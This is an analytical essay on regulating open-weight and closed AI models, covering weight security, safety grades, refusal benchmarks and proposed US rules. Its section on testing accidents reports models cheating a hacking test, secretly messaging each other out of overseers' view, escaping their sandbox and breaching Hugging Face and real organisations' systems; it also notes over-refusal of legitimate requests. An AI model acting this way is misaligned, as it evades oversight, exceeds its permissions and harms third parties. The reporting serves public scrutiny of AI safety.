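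People also disagree about how much weight to give the evidence on the other side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), which reported his warning, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to execute code on any ExploitBench task. But Kimi K3 was an earlier and weaker model than the one Brockman was discussing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows how quickly such reassurances can become outdated. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved any of the scenarios in the firm's hardest set of attacks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer.

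### Making open weights safer

Open-weight developers can reduce the risk before they publish. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because it is harder for a user to teach a model knowledge it never had than to strip out a trained refusal. In joint research by UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, this filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, without much loss of performance elsewhere.

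Filtering training data works better for some dangers than for others. Casper and colleagues find good results where developers filter out a whole technical field, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons, but poor results for general tendencies like toxicity. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. One successful version used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering also doesn't prevent a user from giving the model the missing information later, for instance by letting it search a collection of papers.

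The knowledge needed to hack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to repair it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Filtering is therefore best supported for biology, but the strongest evidence that open-weight models have become dangerous is about hacking.

Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners examine the model, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. The delay gave defenders some time, but it's less clear that the safeguards will last. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who run the published weights themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the trained refusals are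 sure to come with every copy. Researchers are trying to make such refusals harder to remove, but UK AISI reports that users can undo the current versions within minutes.

Two open-weight developers with equally capable models may pose quite different risks if one has filtered biology out of its training data and the other hasn't. A test of what a skilled outsider can extract from the weights would detect the difference and give the second developer a reason to filter its data too. A law that depends only on whether a developer has published its weights would treat the two alike.

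## Are weak security and missing safety tests found only among the rivals?

The safeguards on a closed model work only while its developer keeps the weights private. Someone who steals the weights has the same access that an open-weight developer gives everyone, possibly to a more capable model. A closed developer that calls its competitors dangerous therefore has to secure its own systems well, and it also has to test its models. Keeping the weights private doesn't ensure that it does either.

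### What a thief gets

RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, explained why weights are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief with the weights avoids that expense. To use the model without restrictions or monitoring, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be inferred from them. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

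In the earlier example, safeguards cut a very capable closed model's residual risk from 100 units to 5. The risk goes back up to 100 if someone steals the weights. If the probability of theft is p, the expected residual risk is

(1 − p) × 5 + p × 100 = 5 + 95p

A 10% chance of theft nearly triples the closed model's risk, to 14.5 units. At about a 37% chance, the closed model is as risky as the open-weight model in the same example, which had a residual risk of 40. These figures assume that theft does as much harm as publication. That is too pessimistic if the thief doesn't share the model, though a thief backed by a government might do more damage than many ordinary criminals.

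RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Each level's requirements build on those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
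| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Facilities and hardware that take years to plan |

RAND offered the levels as benchmarks, not as a legal standard, but companies and their critics have since used them to measure security. RAND has also outlined ways to enforce AI security, including government standards for high-risk developers and certification by an industry consortium. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* added a similar set of levels for know-how, which is harder to protect because an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

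RAND left published models out of its scope because there is no value in securing one copy of something anyone can download. A security standard for weights would therefore cost closed developers the most, and an open-weight developer would have to meet it only until release, or for models it keeps to itself. A closed developer that asked for such a rule would easily pass the cost-incidence test. Yet the open-weight developer would avoid most of the cost by publishing the weights that the standard is meant to protect from theft. If a model is too dangerous to let a criminal steal, its developer needs a good argument for publishing it, so a legislator can't sensibly decide how weights must be secured without also deciding whether they may be published.

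### How well do developers guard their weights?

Outsiders mostly have to guess how secure the frontier companies are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts them at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal gangs but not states. An older comparison, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 believable, though unexplained and inadequate for the models of the time. It also reported that, just before Anthropic had to meet its own security standard, the company added an exclusion for some insiders with access to systems that process the weights, presumably because it couldn't meet the original version.

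*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied committed the developer to securing the weights of models with more dangerous abilities. But these commitments don't show how secure the weights are, and companies have an understandable reason not to publish the details of their defences.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends security of roughly SL4 for any frontier developer whose models pass certain thresholds, such as the ability to automate the work of large research teams or to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, those with the weakest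 protections would set the pace. In its previous policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

This argument applies better to pauses than to security. A company that pauses alone gives up its position and may achieve little, because its competitors carry on, whereas improving its own security protects its model weights even if every other company is careless. That protection helps less if a thief can steal an equally capable model from someone else, so the argument has some force for security, but less than Anthropic's general statement of it suggests.

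The company's timetable is also tight. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set 1 July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of its internal systems, and aimed to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. By its own estimates, it might need something like SL4 before it has finished the hardening. It has built prototypes of much more isolated research systems, but it gave the matching physical security lower priority than other work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic for publishing such goals but notes how far the company has to go.

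Several lapses at Anthropic have become public. In March 2026, a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that in April a handful of people in a private Discord chat got access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond a vendor's systems, The Next Web reported.

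Then in October, outside researchers at Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. It took them less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said the researchers hadn't touched weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its own monitoring had caught some of the activity, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026).

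None of these lapses is known to have led to the theft of Anthropic's model weights. The April group could use Mythos Preview but apparently had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But Anthropic protected that model mainly by restricting who could use it, and this restriction failed on the first day.

Anthropic's record does not show that it is less secure than its competitors, because reporters and researchers pay it a great deal of attention, and a company that nobody investigates will have a clean record. OpenAI has also had a breach. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system and took information about its technology. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing reports on Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. Both companies are known for publishing weights,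 so the leaks are poor evidence of how well they would guard a model they wanted to keep secret. For Chinese open-weight developers, the security of weights matters mainly before publication.

### Who tests before release?

There is more evidence on testing. The broadest comparison is the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew about, judging against absolute standards and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

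| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
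| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers before release, and rewards for people who report problems. The three leading American developers are well ahead in this category, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all fail. Z.ai helped to write Concordia AI's framework for open-weight models, but the institute found no safety framework for Z.ai itself. These findings are the best available support for the view that the proposers' rivals skip the tests.

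The pattern doesn't follow nationality, however. The three companies with failing overall grades are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral), and xAI scores below two Chinese companies.

The gap is also much smaller for "current harms", which includes how models score on safety benchmarks and how well their safeguards resist attack. Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This area also includes military work and the handling of past incidents, so the grades don't reflect only how models behave. Still, the Chinese developers do worst on the procedures that companies carry out and document, and less badly on measured results.

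The grades do not reliably rank the companies by risk, because the institute relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official reports were true. It acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't publish its practices. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The institute did not assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose this.

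The index also rewards some of the behaviour in dispute, which is a more awkward problem for judging proposers. One indicator tracks how companies engage with AI safety legislation, and another records whether they answered the institute's own survey. A developer can therefore improve its grade by campaigning for regulation, so citing the grade as evidence that the campaign is sincere is partly circular. The effect seems small in this case. Both indicators belong to the "information sharing" area, and averaging the letter grades from the other five areas gives the same order, except that Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai.

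No company, including the leaders, scored above D+ for "existential safety", its preparation for extreme risks from future systems. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

The index leaves out Moonshot, which released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation. Outsiders produced *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) after the weights were public. Moonshot put a later model, Kimi K3, online 11 days before the date by which it planned to publish the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI tested the model during that gap. They had little time, but a bad result could have changed the plan to publish.

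Outside tests of refusals also suggest that open-weight developers are behind. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests ten models on 1,290 steps of security tasks, some of which ask for a proof of concept (code showing that a flaw is real) or a full exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every such request. Of the three open-weight models, GLM-5.3 never refused, one refused five times, and the other refused ten times.

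The comparison is imperfect because the open and closed models ran inside different software and had only one attempt at each step. Refusing everything isn't ideal either, since the five strictest models also turned down 157 lower-risk requests for a proof of concept, some of which a defender might reasonably make. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two less strict closed models, complied with more requests than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. The two scored almost equally on the benchmark's measure of refusal quality, so a developer whose models refuse more doesn't necessarily have better judgement.

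Closed weights don't guarantee strong refusals. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tested ten models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 94% against Mistral's small model. The average was 57%, so the other nine models averaged about 62% if each faced the same number of attacks. Those models are now old, but in 2025 few leading developers had models that resisted attacks well. The gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers could control much of this risk.

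### When the developers that test most have the accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, and they had weaker safeguards than customers' versions so that OpenAI could measure the most they could do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release was mainly responsible.

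The models were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI had intended the many copies running at once to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages in shared software and began to divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the copies already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

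OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. The first message dates from 12 May. An internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what these meant. They repaired the software, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The models also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

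By its own account, OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped. It monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. In a separate test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the problem as one it knows how to fix, though METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day.

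The incident also shows that a good grade guarantees little. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI's models had been leaving each other messages for three weeks, which the reviewers had no way to know. The grade may well have been fair, because OpenAI did run more tests than most of its competitors, but its models escaped during one of those tests.

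Anthropic had the same problem and didn't know it. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the company began reviewing the records of its own security tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations (Alspach, 2026; CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a fourth case in September.

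These companies had accidents partly because they test their models, and they deserve some credit for telling the public. A developer that never tests its models for hacking will never lose control of them during a hacking test, and one that never reviews its records will have nothing to disclose. But the credit is limited, because Anthropic found its first three cases only after a competitor's accident prompted it to look, and OpenAI disclosed its accident after the victim had already announced the breach.

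This risk depends more on how capable a model is than on how careful its developer is in general. A model has to be very good at hacking to get out of a well-built test environment, so for now the developers with the strongest models carry most of the risk. That may not last, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

### Which developers carry which risk?

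On the available evidence, missing safety tests, missing safety frameworks and weak refusals are concentrated among the developers that trail the leaders. Several of these developers publish their weights and several are Chinese, but xAI's grades are a reason to check each developer rather than rely on either fact. As far as anyone knows, escapes during testing are concentrated among the most capable developers. Those developers also carry most of the risk of a really dangerous model being stolen, because they have the most dangerous models. The public record can't establish how well any company would withstand a determined state, and it is thinnest for the companies that publish least.

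How often a sincere rule would burden mainly the proposer's rivals therefore depends on what the rule covers. A rule that requires safety tests before release could often do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do much of that work. A rule on the security of model weights or on the use of unreleased models inside a company should rarely do so, since those three would have the most to do.

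An observer can therefore check whether a proposal covers developers' internal models. The model that did most of the damage in July was never going to be released, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. If a leading developer asked for tests before release but opposed any oversight of its internal models, it would be asking for a rule that dealt strictly with its rivals' main weakness but did not cover its own.

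## How can one testing rule for everyone weigh more on open-weight developers?

In June 2026, Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a plan for regulating the most capable AI models, intended mainly for the US government (Anthropic, 2026). It makes no distinction between open and closed models. Developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. Their six-monthly risk reports would also have to cover any internal model that was substantially riskier than those they sell, so the plan covers models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The same rules would apply to open-weight and closed developers, but open-weight developers could find it much harder to comply.

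### What the framework asks for

The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (a measure of computing power) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

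Enforcement matters most for open weights, and here Anthropic lists options without committing to one. Under one option, a government agency could act against a developer on four grounds. Three concern evaluations that are missing, too superficial or done by someone unqualified or biased. The fourth is that the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the developer's models as deployed, "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency would therefore judge the risk that remains after safeguards, not capability alone. It could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it had fixed the problems or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already released.

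Anthropic also proposes an equal-treatment clause that would require the agency to hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". A developer could gain or lose only because of its models' evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. That would stop the agency from penalising a company simply for publishing weights or competing with Anthropic. Results could still differ, because publishing the weights changes what the evaluation finds.

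### One limit, two models

Suppose the agency treats any residual risk above 2 as significant. Two equally capable models would each pose a risk of 10 without safeguards. The first is closed, and its filters, monitoring and account bans stop 90% of harmful attempts. The second is open-weight, and because users can remove or switch off most of its safeguards, they stop only 20%. A third model, also open-weight, is much weaker and has no safeguards. (All the figures are invented.)

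| Model | Risk without safeguards | Harmful attempts that get through | Residual risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, very capable | 10 | 10% | 1 | Passes |
| Open-weight, very capable | 10 | 80% | 8 | Fails |
| Open-weight, weaker | 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 | Passes |

The highest starting risk a model can have and still be released is the limit divided by the share of attempts that get through. That is 2/0.1 = 20 for the closed developer and 2/0.8 = 2.5 for the capable open-weight developer. Under the same limit, the closed developer can therefore release a model eight times as dangerous, before safeguards, as the open-weight developer can.

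The rule burdens open-weight developers heavily, but it treats developers of equal risk alike. A closed developer whose safeguards stopped only 20% of attempts would also score 8 and fail. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports this kind of rule, arguing that developers should have to bring risks down to an acceptable level whether or not they make the "separate business decision" to publish the weights.

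Whoever sets the limit could still show favouritism. Any limit from 1 up to just under 8 lets the closed model through and stops its open-weight equal. A limit of 9 would let both through, and a limit of 0.5 would stop both. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", and a company whose own model scores 1 would benefit from a limit of 2. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that testing by capability, with smaller developers exempt, is the right structure, but that AI labs shouldn't be the only ones to calibrate the thresholds.

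Anthropic's framework acknowledges that a model that is safe to deploy isn't safe if someone can steal it, but it deals with theft in a separate set of security duties. If the evaluator's score counts the loss of control over published weights but leaves out the chance that secret weights are stolen, closed models will look safer than they are, which favors their developers. In the example, theft would raise the closed model's risk from 1 to 10, so a chance of theft above about 11% would push its expected risk past the limit of 2.

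Evaluators would also have to decide which of an open-weight model's safeguards are "active". The capable open-weight model might pass if they counted filters that come with the weights but that any user can leave off, and would fail if they counted only safeguards that survive a determined effort to remove them. Anthropic's text doesn't specify which safeguards count, although the framework that Z.ai helped write favours the stricter approach.

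Failing a test could hurt an open-weight developer more than paying for it. Mishcon de Reya is right that a well-funded laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team, but the framework wouldn't cover the small team. A $5 million evaluation would cost at most 1% of the revenue or research budget that brought a developer within the rules.

Open-weight developers could also face some extra paperwork. A developer would have to publish a new system card, which reports a model's abilities and test results, when it releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar ability. Publishing the weights of a model that was previously available only online would probably count as such a release, so a staged release like Z.ai's could require two cards where a closed release requires one. The second card is well justified because publishing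 the weights changes the risk.

### Why recall works only for closed models

The framework's most severe remedy, restricting a model already in use, has a recent precedent. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards, Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, but the export controls forced the models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

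A similar order to an open-weight developer would shut down the developer's own service but not existing copies of the model, including those at companies that sell access to other developers' models. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once its weights were available. The US government could send those hosts orders too, but it couldn't find every private copy.

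A regulator can't undo a mistaken approval of open weights, so it has a reason to be stricter before release. Suppose one in ten models that pass the tests has a serious flaw, and a flawed model does 5 units of harm a month. If the regulator discovers the flaw after a month and has a closed model switched off, the expected harm per approved model is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units. If the model is open-weight and people keep misusing it at the same rate for two years, the expected harm is 0.1 × 5 × 24 = 12 units. In practice the harm would probably fade as people repaired the weaknesses it exploited. Even so, a careful regulator might want more evidence about the open-weight model than about a closed model with the same test score. Anthropic's framework doesn't require this extra evidence.

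The remedies in Anthropic's framework seem designed for closed models. Quartz (2026) described the framework as a call for legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, but the agency in Anthropic's main option acts after a violation, on models "as deployed". By then, an open-weight developer has already released the weights. The agency could still fine the developer or stop it from releasing new models until it corrects the violation, but nobody can correct the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Read literally, the text could bar a developer from releasing any new model, even a safe one, because of one bad release. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, and the agency could accept evidence about the next model instead of a correction to the old one. Testing before release, which Amodei called for in July, would suit open-weight models much better.

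The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, deals with the timing more directly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk may be present or impending, so the Secretary could issue an order before a model is published. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Under that definition, the model must also materially contribute to the incident in one of several listed ways.

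A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The orders would also apply to modified versions of a model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other people who know of the order and act in concert with them. Someone who downloaded the weights a month before the order and has no connection to the developer doesn't seem to be bound. A commercial host is a harder case, which a court might have to decide. An order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it would do little about copies that strangers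 already have.

The bill also covers one of the closed developers' main weaknesses, because orders can restrict internal use. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add provisions on containing models. On present evidence, those provisions would fall mainly on the developers with the most capable models, which are closed.

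### Which dangerous developers would the rules miss?

Elm, another imaginary developer, earns $100 million a year, spends $400 million on research and publishes an open-weight model with a residual risk of 8. Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover Elm, however much computing power it used. A competitor with an identical model and $600 million in AI revenue would have to comply in full. The rule could therefore exempt some of the rivals that Anthropic's critics want to protect, along with the risk they carry.

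Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal started at $100 million in revenue, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and its 2026 framework raised that figure fivefold. The higher threshold supports Amodei's claim that the company tries to spare smaller competitors, but it also leaves a bigger gap in the rule. Anthropic can't avoid this trade-off as long as it uses a developer's size as a proxy for risk.

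The revenue test especially benefits open-weight developers. When a customer pays a hosting company to run a published model, the developer may receive nothing. An open-weight model could be used worldwide while its developer's AI revenue stayed below $500 million.

The limit on training operations has a similar weakness. Amodei has said that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. If so, a company could use it to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling its models would be the most likely to stay under the limit. Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

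The FRONTIER Act divides developers into tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains:

| Rule | Training operations | Money | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500m AI revenue or $1bn AI research a year | Tests, risk reports, independent evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act: every frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ | No minimum | Report on each new model, incident reports, emergency orders |
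| FRONTIER Act: large | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in three years | Published safety framework, yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI spending in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

If Elm used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the Act would require it to report on the model and would expose it to emergency orders, even if it had no revenue. If Elm used 3 × 10²⁵, it would escape both sets of rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, as saying the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the forefront. That describes the upper tiers better than the lowest one, which is the tier that matters for a small developer with a dangerous model. But the lowest tier has no verifier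 to warn the Secretary, who might not learn of the danger until after publication.

Another gap in the bill could widen because the Commerce Department would be allowed to raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, more of these models could fall below 10²⁶ operations, and officials would need Congress to bring them back under the rule. Anthropic's version doesn't have this restriction, and an agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

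It is hard to tell which open-weight developers Anthropic's framework would cover. Meta and Microsoft certainly have enough revenue, so whether it covers them depends on how much computing power they use. Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models, probably meets the revenue test too, since Kahn reports that it wants to increase its annual cloud and AI revenue fivefold to $100 billion. Z.ai is a public company, so a regulator could check its accounts, but outsiders have less financial information about private companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek. Reflection AI, an American company that plans to publish weights, had not yet released a public model in July. The FRONTIER Act would resolve some of this uncertainty, as *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out, by creating a public register of developers in its upper two tiers and requiring them to disclose their owners.

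It is easier to write a law that covers a foreign developer than to make that developer comply. The Act's definitions include any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to cover Moonshot. But a fine means little to a company with no American assets, and an American ban on hosting its model wouldn't stop a criminal from running it elsewhere. Lambert (2026) likewise argues in *6 months to live for open models* that if a banned model is still legal in China, someone with bad intentions can very easily get it there.

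As a result, an American testing rule could bind Meta and Reflection while leaving the Chinese developers of more capable open-weight models mostly alone. Two developers with the same risk would then bear different burdens because of where they are, which is a serious defect in a safety rule. The rule would also be a poor way for Anthropic to hold back its rivals, since its strongest open-weight competitors are Chinese companies. Sacks's objection that China "will not adopt the same constraints" is better supported than his theory of Anthropic's motives.

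Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, even if that means getting the Chinese Communist Party to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would be in China's interest too. Lambert also believes only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, but he doesn't think one is close.

By contrast, the Trump administration's voluntary framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He may be right, but exempting every open-weight model favors open-weight developers over closed ones. Under a binding rule with the same exemption, a closed model with a residual risk of 5 would fail the test, while an open-weight model with a residual risk of 8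 would not be tested.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 made these questions urgent in July, when it alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. According to PPC Land's summary of that report, the possible measures included cutting Chinese laboratories off from the US unless they had a licence, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all of them, but the balance within the administration was shifting.

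Four days later, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter against restrictions. The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Reflection. The list soon grew to 77. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that hadn't signed.

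The letter argues that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It lists rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness and doesn't object to testing.

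Critics quickly took Anthropic's absence as evidence. Sacks accused the top closed-model companies of wanting Washington to get rid of their open-source rivals, and afterwards said they had "laid their cards on the table". Lambert had already called Anthropic's campaign against distillation "the definition of regulatory capture", because the company would benefit if the US banned the Chinese developers it accuses.

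Anthropic published Amodei's answer on 27 July, hours after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, according to Forkast. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Instead, he wanted controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Only the testing rule would treat every developer alike. The chip controls target China, and his case for acting against distillation is mostly about Chinese companies, so his defence of equal testing doesn't address Lambert's complaint.

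Amodei agreed with much of what the letter says about access, competition and control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's example was cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Both could be right about their own example, which is a reason to test each danger separately.

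The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which may be the two sides' deepest disagreement. Amodei wants to know what a model can do before anyone releases it. If a regulator waits until an open-weight model causes harm, it will be too late to recall the model.

Signing the letter or refusing to sign it reveals little about a company's motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it has a commercial reason to want more open models. Google and OpenAI depend on closed models, as Anthropic does, but they gave up little by signing because the letter didn't commit them to publish anything. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they support open weights, and Anthropic's refusal isn't proof that it wants a ban.

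An unnamed source's claim in an Axios report, which PPC Land summarises, is more relevant. The source said that leading AI laboratories or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. If Anthropic was among them, Amodei's denial was false. But the source named no company, and nothing else published in the dispute confirms the claim.

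### Does testing amount to a ban?

The critics' better argument is that Anthropic's testing rule would produce a ban without Anthropic having to ask for one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes this argument. Amodei supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The essay's author, Scott Alexander, found nothing in Amodei's statement that dealt with this, and thought it invited readers to "draw the obvious conclusion". Alexander describes himself as neutral on open weights and doubts that they are sustainable in the long run.

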